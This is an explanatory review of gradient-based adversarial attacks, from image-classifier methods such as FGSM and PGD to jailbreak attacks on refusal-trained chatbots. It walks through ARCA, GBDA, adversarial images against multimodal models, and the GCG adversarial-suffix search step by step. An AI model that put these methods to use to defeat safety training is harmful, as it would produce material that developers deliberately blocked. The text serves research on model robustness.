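# Gradient-based adversarial attacks, from image classifiers to language models

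## How gradient attacks on image classifiers work, and what refusal training does

A gradient-based adversarial attack uses a machine-learning model's own gradients to find an input that makes the model misbehave. The gradient here is the direction and rate at which the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is, changes when the input changes slightly. Developers use a closely related gradient during training to adjust the model's weights and reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input instead. The result is an adversarial example, an input optimised to make a model behave in a way its developers did not intend. From 2013 onwards, researchers developed these methods on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. In 2023 they applied them to chatbots, to get answers to requests that the developers had trained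 the models to refuse.

### Attacks on images, 2013 to 2017

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took a picture that a network labelled correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network output that label while keeping every pixel value within its legal range. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for the wrong label. They made AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, label a handful of unrelated pictures as ostriches, using changes that a person could hardly see.

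On handwritten digits, random noise so heavy that the digits were barely readable (a standard deviation of 1, on pixel values from 0 to 1) still left the classifier right 51% of the time. Optimised changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought its accuracy to zero. So the direction of a change mattered much more than its size.

Security researchers arrived at much the same procedure while studying how easily a malicious file could evade a detector. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013, describes an attack on a detector that gives malicious files high scores and harmless files low ones. The attack changes the file by a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. If this takes the file further from the original than a set limit, the algorithm moves it back to the edge of the permitted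 region. The process repeats until the score stops falling. In a test on PDF malware, the attacker could add keywords to a file but not remove any, and 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough to evade a linear classifier.

Neural networks looked far more robust in the same test because their score was nearly flat for most malicious files, which left the attack almost no gradient to follow. When the team added a term that drew the attack towards typical harmless files, it succeeded much more often. This is an early case of a weak attack making a model look robust.

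Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, cut the search down to a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The attack changes every pixel value in the image by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. With an ε of 0.25 on handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers.

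Small changes to an image can change a classifier's output because their effects add up across many inputs. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel consists of 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Suppose an attacker can change each number by at most 8/255, or about 0.03, which is 8 levels on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file. Suppose also that the classifier multiplies each number by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the products, and outputs "cat" if the total is above zero. Changing one number by the full 8/255 shifts the total by only about 0.0003. But an attacker who knows the signs of the weights can change all 3,072 numbers in the direction that lowers the total, which reduces it by about 0.96. A picture that originally scored 0.9 would then fall below zero and no longer be classified as "cat".

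Random noise of the same size has no such effect, because roughly half of its shifts raise the total and half lower it. The remainder is typically around 0.017, about 55 times (the square root of 3,072) smaller than the attacker's shift. Goodfellow and colleagues give the attacker's total shift as ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the count of input numbers. It therefore grows with the size of the image even though no single number changes by more. Real networks are not linear, and the idea that they are linear enough for this argument to apply is one of several competing explanations of why the attacks work.

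A single step assumes that the slope at the original picture holds all the way to the edge of the permitted region. Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops that assumption and measures the slope again after every step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard image attack. Its update rule is:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

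Here x is the original picture and $x^t$ is the altered picture after t steps. L is the loss, θ is the network's weights, and y is the correct label. $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient, which has one number per pixel value, positive where increasing that value would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only each number's sign, and α is the step size. S is the set of permitted changes, here those that change no pixel value by more than ε. If a step changes the picture by more than S permits, the projection Π brings it back within the limit.

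For this kind of limit, the projection is just clipping. Suppose a pixel value starts at 100 on the 0-to-255 scale, with an ε of 8 and steps of 2. If the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The next step would make it 110, so the projection sets it back to 108. If the gradient's sign then flips because changes to other pixels have altered the slope, the value drops to 106.

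Mądry and colleagues ran the attack with these settings on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour pictures in ten classes. An ordinarily trained network got 95.2% of the 10,000 unaltered test pictures right. After the one-step attack it got 32.7% right, and after 20 steps of PGD, 3.5%. (Their remedy was to train on such attacked pictures, which lifted the last figure to 45.8% and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures to 87.3%.)

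They also argued for treating PGD as a yardstick. For a few sample pictures, they started the attack from 100,000 random points inside the permitted region. The runs ended in many different places, but the final losses were close together, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone will find inputs with much higher loss. The experiments used small images, and they conceded that there might be isolated, more damaging points that gradient methods rarely reach.

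### What the attacker can see, and how far one attack carries

All of these are white-box attacks, in which the attacker can read the model's weights and compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs. By 2016, researchers had found ways around most of the protection that comes from keeping an image classifier on a private server.

The weak point of these attacks is transfer, the success of an attack on a model other than the one it was optimised on. Szegedy and colleagues noticed this from the start. They trained separate networks on two halves of a set of 60,000 digits. Digits altered to fool a network from one half raised the error of a network from the other half only to 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of equal strength. When they scaled the alterations up to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error reached 43%, compared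 with 2.7% for random noise of that strength. Mądry and colleagues found much stronger transfer on CIFAR-10 between two copies of a small network that differed only in their random starting weights. Pictures optimised on one copy cut the other's accuracy to 6.6%, close to the 1.2% under a direct white-box attack.

Transfer gives an outsider a recipe. Biggio and colleagues had already tried a version of it, in which the attacker trains a stand-in detector on 100 sample files, attacks the stand-in, and then uses the result against the real one. The success rate was only slightly lower than with full knowledge. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did it without a ready-made training set:

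1. Collect a few typical inputs, say ten pictures of each digit, and ask the target model to label them.
2. Train a substitute network on those labels.
3. Make new inputs by nudging the old ones in the directions in which the substitute's output changes most, have the target label these as well, and train again. Repeat this a few times.
4. Run a white-box attack on the substitute and send the resulting pictures to the target.

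"Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" tested its method on classifiers trained through the researchers' own accounts with three companies' online services. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial images, Amazon's 96.19% and Google's 88.94%.

A universal attack uses a single alteration that works on many different inputs, so once it is built, an attacker can add it to new inputs without computing gradients or querying the model. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built one by going through 10,000 pictures one at a time. Whenever the current alteration failed to change a picture's label, they computed the smallest extra change that would do it, added that to the alteration, and projected the sum back inside the size limit. The finished alteration moved no pixel value by more than 10 levels out of 255, and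 it changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of 50,000 pictures not used to build it, depending on which of six networks it was built for. On the five networks it was not built for, an alteration still changed between 39% and 74% of labels.

### How a chat model turns text into numbers

Like an image classifier, a language model computes with numbers, but text takes more preparation than an image. A program first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each token then becomes a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the token's position and zeros everywhere else. If the vocabulary were "the, cat, dog, sat, ran", the vector for "dog" would be (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The model multiplies this vector by a table with one row per token, which selects the row for "dog". That row, a list of decimal numbers,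 is the token's embedding, and every later computation in the model works on embeddings.

The model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) write the probability that the next token is $x_{n+1}$, given the n tokens so far, as $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$. The chat program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, building the reply one token at a time. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a joint probability of 0.36.

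Each step from the one-hot vectors to the final probability is differentiable, so someone who holds the weights can compute how the probability of any given reply would respond to a small change in any entry of any one-hot vector, just as for pixel values. But a pixel can change by as little as 8/255, while a token can only be replaced by another whole token, such as "dog" by "cat". Biggio and colleagues had touched on the same problem for inputs that can only change in whole steps, and suggested choosing the permitted neighbour whose change lines up best with the gradient.

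A chat model's input also follows a fixed layout. The developer's instructions come first, then the conversation so far, with special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that this limits the attacker somewhat, because the user can write anything in their own message but can't change the earlier turns or the marker that follows the message and opens the model's reply.

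### Refusal training and jailbreaks

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text, mostly from the internet. The resulting model continues text well, but it doesn't reliably follow instructions, and it reproduces the abuse and prejudice in its sources. Fine-tuning, a shorter second round of training, is meant to fix both problems. In instruction tuning, developers write example requests with the replies they want, and adjust the model's weights to make those replies more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge which of the model's replies they prefer, a separate model learns to predict their judgement as a score, and developers then train the language model to produce replies that score highly. Refusal training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline harmful requests, either through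 example replies that politely decline or through human judges favouring replies that decline.

Refusals were not a priority at first. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI told the people labelling the training data to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, and reversed that order only in the final evaluation. The team was still exploring refusal training, and already worried that the model might over-generalise and turn down innocuous requests. According to the survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), RLHF typically combines several kinds of human judgement into one score, so giving safety more weight tends to increase refusals overall, including refusals of harmless requests.

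Refusal training does not remove the model's ability to write the harmful reply. Zou and colleagues describe it as after-the-fact repair of a model that can already produce the material. The training makes the model likely to continue a harmful request with a refusal and unlikely to answer it, at least when the request resembles those in the training data.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Until mid-2023, people typically devised jailbreaks by hand. Carlini and colleagues compare these to social engineering, as when users told ChatGPT that they were researchers studying the harms of language models and needed samples of what a model should not say. Wei and colleagues, in *Jailbroken* (2023), traced such tricks to two weaknesses in training. The first is competing objectives. For instance, a user can attach a harmless-looking instruction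 about how the reply should begin. Training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, so its tendency to follow this one conflicts with its tendency to refuse the request. The second is mismatched generalisation. The model learns its general abilities from a vast range of text, but its safety training covers a much narrower range, so it can carry out some requests that it has not learned to refuse. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still starts from this diagnosis, and tests whether tricks that fail individually succeed in combination.

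Handwritten jailbreaks are poor evidence of how safe a model is. When they work, they show that the model can be broken, but when they stop working, it's unclear whether the model has become robust or people have run out of ideas. Carlini and colleagues also complained that jailbreaks were hard to study scientifically. Image researchers had a better test in gradient-based attacks, under which a CIFAR-10 network that scored 95.2% on ordinary pictures scored only 3.5%. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses every harmful request on a test list may still fail under attack.

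There was also a reason to expect chatbots to be easier to attack than image classifiers. An altered picture has to pass for the original, whereas a user who wants a forbidden answer only has to fool the model, and can add any string of tokens to the request, including gibberish. In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues asked whether "aligned" models, meaning those tuned to their developers' aims, were also "adversarially aligned", meaning that a model that refuses ordinary harmful requests still refuses when an optimiser has searched for the worst possible input.

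## Why the first text attacks failed: tests with known solutions

By the middle of 2023, researchers had spent more than five years building gradient-based attacks on text models. When Carlini and colleagues tried two leading ones on a chatbot with refusal training, the attacks almost always failed. This could mean that the chatbot was robust, or that the attacks were too weak to find the inputs that would break it. There was good reason to suspect the attacks, because a gradient is a much poorer guide to changing a token than to changing a pixel. To find out which explanation was right, the team tested the attacks on problems whose solutions they already had.

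### Estimating the effect of a token swap

The gradient over a one-hot vector has one number for each token in the vocabulary. Suppose the current token is "dog". The gradient's number for "cat", written $g_{\text{cat}}$, is the rate at which the loss would change if the "cat" entry rose slightly above zero. Swapping "dog" for "cat" moves the "dog" entry from 1 to 0 and the "cat" entry from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss is:

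$$\Delta L \approx g_{\text{cat}} - g_{\text{dog}}$$

One backward pass, the computation that produces gradients, estimates the effect of putting each token in the vocabulary at each position. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, an attacker can estimate the effects of 600,000 swaps with about as much computation as a few runs of the model. Computing the exact effects would take 600,000 runs.

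The estimate is accurate only if the loss keeps changing at the same rate from one token to the other. An image attack moves the input only a tiny distance, but two tokens can be far apart. Suppose, for example, that each token's embedding is a single number z and the loss is (z − 1)². The current token is at z = 0, where the loss is 1, and three other tokens are available at 1, 3 and −2. The slope at z = 0 is −2, so the predicted loss after a move to z is 1 − 2z.

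| Move from z = 0 to | Predicted loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (a small step, not a real token) | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | −5 | 4 |
| −2 | 5 | 9 |

The prediction for the small, image-style step is almost exact. Among the real tokens, the token at 3 has the lowest predicted loss, −5, which is impossible because a squared loss can't be negative. Its true loss is 4, so the swap increases the loss. The token at 1, which solves the problem, ranks second.

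Attack designers have dealt with this in two ways. Discrete search moves only between real tokens and uses the gradient to choose which ones to try. Continuous relaxation takes small steps through the points between tokens and turns the result back into tokens at some stage.

### Discrete search: HotFlip, universal triggers and AutoPrompt

The formula above comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which used it to attack a classifier that reads news stories one character at a time and sorts them into four topics. The attack estimates the effect of every possible character change, applies the most promising ones, and computes a new gradient for the altered text before choosing the next change. It keeps the ten best partly altered texts at each stage, a method called beam search, so one bad early choice does not ruin the attack. When allowed to change up to 10% of the characters,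 it made the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the stories.

It was harder to fool classifiers by swapping whole words than by changing letters. Changing one letter rarely alters what a sentence means, but changing "good" to "bad" does, and a classifier should then change its answer. So Ebrahimi and colleagues only allowed a swap if the two words had similar embeddings and were the same part of speech. Under these rules, one or two swaps fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 film reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

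*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) dropped the requirement to preserve meaning. Its method is the text version of a universal attack: it searches for a short sequence of tokens that will push a model to a chosen answer when placed before or after any input. The search uses the gradient, averaged over a batch of inputs, to shortlist tokens for each position. It then runs the model on the shortlisted tokens and keeps the sequences with the lowest actual loss.

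The exact check can correct a bad estimate. In the toy case, a shortlist of two would contain the tokens at 3 and 1, and running the model on both would show that the one at 1 is better. Wallace and colleagues reported that a longer shortlist greatly improved their results on a sentiment classifier.

A three-word trigger cut one sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. The team also optimised a six-token trigger to make racist text more probable in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. With this trigger, 63 of 100 samples from the model contained an explicitly racist statement. It worked about as often on a version of GPT-2 three times the size.

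These were easy targets, though. Nobody had trained GPT-2 to refuse anything, and some of the classifiers had learned shortcuts from flawed training data. In one task, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the best trigger words were mostly words associated with the target label in the training set.

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used much the same search for a harmless purpose. They wanted to know what a language model had learned before anyone fine-tuned it for a task, so they turned each task into a fill-in-the-blank question and searched for extra tokens that made the right answer more probable. Each step of the search has three parts:

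1. Pick one position in the prompt.
2. Use the gradient to shortlist the k tokens that should raise the probability of the right answer most.
3. Run the model k times, once with each token in place, and keep the best.

A prompt found with AutoPrompt let the language model RoBERTa judge the sentiment of film reviews with 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for a handwritten prompt. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the suffix attack that Zou and colleagues published in July 2023, modifies AutoPrompt slightly by considering swaps at every position in each step.

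### Continuous relaxation: GBDA and PEZ

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced GBDA (gradient-based distributional attack), which avoids the jump between tokens by optimising probabilities. GBDA gives every token in the vocabulary a probability at each position, and the model receives the average of the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. The probabilities can change by small amounts, so ordinary gradient descent works on them. The loss can also include terms that keep the text fluent and close in meaning to the original.

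This approach can fail because the model may respond to an average very differently from how it responds to any real token. In the toy case, a probability of 0.6 on the token at 3 and 0.4 on the token at −2 gives an average of 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1, where the loss is zero. But a text has to contain one token or the other, which gives a loss of 4 or 9.

GBDA reduces this gap with the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the scores behind the probabilities and then sharpens them, so that one token gets most of the weight at each position. Guo and colleagues note that some texts drawn from the final probabilities fail even when the attack has minimised its loss, so they draw repeatedly until one works. This was enough for classifiers. GBDA cut the accuracy of three language models to below 10% on almost every classification task the researchers tried. On a news-sorting task, it cut the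 accuracy of the language model BERT to 2.5%, compared with 10.6% under the strongest earlier attack.

The most direct translation of projected gradient descent (PGD) to text takes a small step from the current token's embedding and then moves to the nearest real token. Wallace and colleagues tried this and found it made progress more slowly than their shortlist method. The toy case suggests that this is because rounding can undo small steps. With a slope of −2 and a step size of 0.1, the attack moves from 0 to 0.2. The nearest token is still the one at 0, so rounding sends the attack back to its starting point, and the same thing happens on the next step.

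Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, described this stalling and fixed it with PEZ, a method drawn from research on training neural networks whose weights can take only a few values. PEZ computes the gradient at the nearest real token but applies the step to a separate, unrounded point that it keeps throughout. In the toy case, the unrounded point moves from 0 to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6. At 0.6 the nearest token is the one at 1, where the loss and the slope are both zero, so the search stops at the right answer. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) classes PEZ as a version of PGD that takes its steps in embedding space.

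Wen and colleagues built PEZ mainly to write prompts for image generators. Given a picture, it found eight-token prompts that reproduced the picture about as well as a specialised tool that used up to 77 tokens, a captioning model and a large bank of stock phrases. This task is forgiving because many prompts lead to a similar picture. Making a chatbot produce a particular phrase it normally avoids is probably much harder.

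### ARCA and failures that nobody could explain

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) went back to discrete search in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*. They wanted to help developers find bad behaviour before releasing a model, such as an inoffensive prompt that leads to an abusive reply. Their algorithm, ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent), can search for the prompt and the reply together, changing one token per step.

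When an attack searches over the reply, the gradient at a reply token reflects how that token affects later tokens, but not how probable the token itself is given the earlier ones. At the last token of the reply, the gradient is zero. ARCA computes the missing part exactly for the whole vocabulary with one run of the model. It estimates the effect on later tokens by averaging the gradients at several randomly chosen tokens, instead of using only the gradient at the current one. Jones and colleagues conjectured that averaging captures the loss as a whole better, because a linear estimate gets worse farther from the token where the gradient was taken.

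Averaging the slopes at the four tokens would not fix the toy case. The slopes are −2, 0, 4 and −6, and their average, −1, still ranks the token at 3 above the one at 1. When each token is a single number, a straight-line estimate always favours a token at one end. So ARCA, like AutoPrompt, runs the model on its highest-ranked candidates before choosing one.

The changes helped ARCA find prompts that GPT-2 would complete with the name of a given US senator. It succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 58% for AutoPrompt and at most 5% for GBDA. When the methods had to find both an inoffensive prompt and an abusive completion of it, ARCA reliably found examples and AutoPrompt found none.

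On toxic replies of three tokens, however, all three methods failed more often than they succeeded. Jones and colleagues pointed out that some of these failures may have been unavoidable, because there may be no prompt that makes GPT-2 produce a particular reply. They therefore also calculated success rates for only the replies that at least one run of one method had produced. On GPT-2, these rates were 58% for ARCA, 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for GBDA. This calculation leaves out every reply that all three methods missed, so it can't show whether those replies were impossible or the methods were too weak.

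### The test on chatbots

Carlini and colleagues faced the same uncertainty when they used ARCA and GBDA to attack a chatbot. They compared GPT-2, which had neither chat training nor refusal training; LLaMA, which had no refusal training; and Vicuna, a version of LLaMA that its developers had fine-tuned to avoid harmful replies. Each trial began with part of an ordinary, harmless conversation. The attack could then add up to 30 tokens to the user's message to try to make the model's reply contain a toxic phrase of one to three tokens.

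The attacks minimised a token-forcing loss, the negative log-probability that the model's reply begins with a chosen sequence. This takes much less computation than generating a whole reply and scoring it for toxicity, and the team found that a model that began with something harmful tended to continue that way. They also made the task more realistic than in the ARCA study, where the attacker controlled the text directly before the model's output. In the chatbots, the fixed marker that opens the reply always came between the attacker's text and the output.

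| Model | ARCA, tokens before the user's question | ARCA, tokens after it | GBDA, tokens before | GBDA, tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

With tokens after the question, ARCA's success rate fell from 61% on LLaMA, which had no refusal training, to 8% on Vicuna, which did. This drop doesn't by itself show that refusal training is a strong defence, because ARCA could also fail for reasons unrelated to a model's safety. With the tokens before the question, it succeeded only 2% of the time on LLaMA.

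To measure how weak the attacks were, the team adapted a method that Roland Zimmermann and others had proposed for checking robustness evaluations. The idea is to give the attack a problem that certainly has a solution and see whether it finds one. They built each problem backwards, using GPT-2:

1. Take a short piece of text from Wikipedia that nearly always leads to the same next token. After "Barack", for instance, the next token is almost always "Obama".
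2. Put many different token sequences in front of it and record what GPT-2 outputs each time. Try every sequence of a given length, or a million random ones if there are too many.
3. Pick the rarest output that appeared. With "The first name [" in front of "Barack", for example, the model would probably output a closing bracket.
4. Give the attack the original text and the rare output, and ask it to find any sequence that produces that output.

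Choosing the target first would have been much harder, because even a brute-force search might never have found an input that produced it. The team worked backwards instead, so they knew a solution to every problem before the attack began. They set the problems so that the target output had a probability of about one in a million, and let the attacker control 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens. They averaged the results over eight sets of problems. In some runs, they gave the attacks more tokens than the known solution used.

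| Tokens the attack could use | Problems ARCA solved | Problems GBDA solved |
|---|---|---|
| As many as the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

ARCA missed nearly nine in ten solutions that a brute-force search had found. Extra tokens should make a problem easier because they add sequences that might work, but with ten times as many tokens, ARCA still failed about 70% of the time. The low success rates on Vicuna were therefore very weak evidence that Vicuna was robust, because an attack that usually misses known solutions would produce low rates whether or not a chatbot was vulnerable.

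The test does not show that an input exists that would break Vicuna. The problems used GPT-2, because a brute-force search on a larger model would have taken too much compute, and the targets were rare but harmless tokens. Carlini and colleagues argued that an attack that fails on GPT-2, the easier model, is unlikely to succeed on a model with refusal training. That seems reasonable, but getting past a refusal is a different task from producing an unusual next token, and an attack could do well on one and badly on the other. The test also covers only solutions common enough for brute force to find, so an attack that passes may still miss rarer ones. Passing is therefore a minimum requirement, and a failure is more informative.

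### Attacking through images

To find out whether models with refusal training had such weaknesses at all, Carlini and colleagues avoided the problem of discrete tokens by attacking chat models that also accept images. A separate network turns the image into a series of vectors, which in many of these systems enter the language model in the same way as word embeddings. The path from the pixels to the probability of a reply is differentiable, so an attacker can run PGD on the image just as against an image classifier.

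The team started from random noise and ran PGD for up to 500 steps to make the reply begin with a chosen toxic phrase. They put no real limit on how far the picture could change, because it did not have to look like any other image. The attack succeeded every time on all four models they tried: LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4. The changes needed to the starting picture were small, and smallest for LLaVA.

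In other trials, when asked for a vile letter to a neighbour, the models wrote a polite complaint about noise. With an adversarial picture attached to the request, they wrote a page of abuse. The pictures also made a model answer a question it had previously declined, about committing a violent crime. Its advice was poor, and the team attributed this to the model's limited ability.

The Mini GPT-4 results are especially useful because its developers connected an image network to Vicuna without changing Vicuna's weights. Text attacks had broken a Vicuna model in at most 8% of trials, while the image attack broke the Vicuna-based system in every trial. So refusal training had not removed the harmful behaviour, and an attacker who could supply continuous vectors could reliably trigger it.

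Based on the image attacks and the known-solution tests, Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack might also make an aligned language model produce harmful output. The evidence is suggestive but incomplete, because an image can produce vectors that correspond to no word, whereas typed text can only use the fixed list of embeddings in the vocabulary. The fact that some vectors broke these models therefore did not show that a string of real tokens could do the same. The team called for stronger text attacks to settle the question, and proposed that researchers should not consider an attack reliable unless it could at least solve the GPT-2 problems.

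## The 2023 suffix attack and its results on open models

In July 2023, a month after Carlini and colleagues called for stronger text attacks, Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It searches for an adversarial suffix, a string of optimised tokens that the attacker adds to the end of a request. On two open chat models with about 7 billion weights each, its suffixes got answers to most of the harmful requests in a test set. GCG combines an objective that covers only the opening of the reply, a search over every position in the suffix, and a way of optimising one suffix for many requests and models at once. Earlier researchers had used something close to each of these, and Zou and colleagues credited their results to the combination.

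### An objective that covers only the opening

An attack could minimise the loss for a complete harmful answer that the attacker writes in advance, but Zou and colleagues saw two problems with this. A request usually has many possible answers, and the model may assign the attacker's version a much lower probability than others it could give. A full answer also fits only one request, so it doesn't help in finding a suffix that works on many.

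At the other extreme, the attacker could optimize the suffix to elicit just one word of agreement. This had often been enough in attacks through images, but a text suffix could tell the model to forget the request and tell a joke instead. The model would agree to tell the joke, so the loss would be low even though the attack had failed.

Zou and colleagues therefore chose as their target an opening that agrees to the request and restates it. If someone asked how to fold a paper boat, the target would be only a short phrase agreeing to explain how to fold a paper boat. The restatement keeps the reply on the subject, and a model that has begun this way usually goes on to give the answer. Later researchers looked inside the models to find out why.

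Some handwritten jailbreaks simply instructed the model to begin this way, which Zou and colleagues found only marginally successful. GCG instead searches for whatever tokens make the opening probable, whether or not they make sense as an instruction. The token-forcing loss it minimises is:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{*}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

Here $x_{1:n}$ is the whole input, including the developer's instructions, the markers between turns, the request and the suffix. The target opening, $x^{*}_{n+1:n+H}$, is $H$ tokens long, and $p$ is the product of the probabilities of those tokens. The attacker can change only the suffix.

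Suppose the opening has four tokens, with probabilities of 0.02, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Their product is 0.0072, so the loss is 4.93. The first probability is low because the model is more likely to start with a refusal, while the later ones are higher because each word follows naturally from the one before. If a change to the suffix raises the first probability to 0.10, the product becomes 0.036 and the loss falls to 3.32.

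### One step of the search

GCG starts from a meaningless suffix of 20 tokens, such as a row of identical punctuation marks. Each step then changes one token:

1. Run the model on the request, the current suffix and the target opening, and compute the gradient of the loss. For each of the 20 positions, this gives one number per token in the vocabulary.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens whose numbers are most negative, which are the ones that should lower the loss most.
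3. Make 512 candidate suffixes. For each one, copy the current suffix, pick a position at random, and replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 512 candidates and measure the actual loss of each.
5. Make the candidate with the lowest loss the new suffix, and start again.

HotFlip subtracts the current token's number, but the ranking in step 2 does not. All the candidates for a position replace the same token, so subtracting it would not change their order. GCG draws candidates from all positions and picks the one with the lowest measured loss, so it doesn't need the gradient to compare positions.

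Step 4 corrects bad estimates, as the same check does in AutoPrompt. But GCG adopts the best of the 512 candidates even if the current suffix has a lower loss, so the loss can rise from one step to the next. This may help the search leave a suffix that no single swap can improve.

GCG's algorithm differs from AutoPrompt's only in that it spreads its tests in each step over all 20 positions instead of one. This could matter when few positions offer useful swaps. Suppose that only 5 of the 20 do, and that one in ten of the shortlisted tokens at those positions lowers the loss. AutoPrompt would pick a useful position in a quarter of its steps and make no progress in the others. About 128 of GCG's 512 candidates would fall on the useful positions, and about 13 of those would lower the loss, so GCG would make progress at nearly every step.

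Zou and colleagues gave both methods a shortlist of 256 tokens per position and 512 tests per step. AutoPrompt tests tokens at only one position per step, so at least half of its tests would repeat others. This could explain some of the gap between the two methods.

### What the search costs

The size of the search depends on the vocabulary. Vicuna builds on the original LLaMA, whose vocabulary has 32,000 tokens according to *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* (2023). *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) gives the same figure for Llama 2. For a suffix of 20 tokens, the numbers are:

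| Stage | Calculation | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Possible single-token swaps | 20 × 32,000 | 640,000 |
| Swaps on the shortlists | 20 × 256 | 5,120 |
| Swaps tested in each step | set by the attacker | 512 |
| Tests over 500 steps | 500 × 512 | 256,000 |

GCG therefore tests one in every 1,250 possible swaps at each step. Testing every swap would take 320 million runs of the model over 500 steps.

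The 640,000 is an upper limit. Geiping, Stein and colleagues (2024) point out in *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* that Zou and colleagues searched only tokens made of ASCII characters, the basic letters, digits and symbols on an English keyboard. An attacker has to send the suffix as text, which the chat program splits into tokens again, sometimes in different places. When the split differs, the model receives a different sequence from the one GCG optimised. Keeping to ASCII tokens makes this less common.

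*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) gives a matching total, with a budget of 513,000 model evaluations for the attack over two models. That is 256,500 per model, or exactly 500 steps of 512 tests and one gradient computation each. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) counts a gradient computation as equivalent to three ordinary runs of the model, so it would account for only about 0.6% of a step with 512 candidates.

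Attackers can vary the number of candidates. *Risk Under Pressure* assumes 128 per step, while *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a later account for general readers by Zou, Wang and colleagues, mentions about 200. Fewer candidates reduce the computation per step but also the chances of finding a good swap. A larger vocabulary lowers those chances too. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so there would be about 2.6 million possible swaps per step, and 512 tests would cover only one in 5,000.

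For these reasons, text attacks need far more computation than image attacks. According to Jain and colleagues, one to five gradient computations can be enough to fool an image classifier, while GCG needs 100,000 to a million times as much computation as image attacks. They therefore argued that researchers should limit how much computation text attackers can use, rather than how much they can change the input.

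### One suffix for many requests and models

If a suffix works on only one request, the attacker must repeat the search for every new one. To find a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues used GCG to minimise the sum of the losses for 25 requests. Each request had its own target opening, which restated that request, but all 25 shared the same 20 suffix tokens.

GCG starts with one of the 25 requests and adds the next only when the suffix works on every request so far, which gave better results than starting with all 25. It also limits each request's gradient to a length of one before adding the gradients together, because otherwise a single request with a very steep loss could decide the shortlist for the others.

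This multiplies the computation, because GCG has to run each candidate on every request it is using. If it used all 25 requests from the start, 500 steps would take 6.4 million runs of the model. Adding the requests gradually takes fewer runs.

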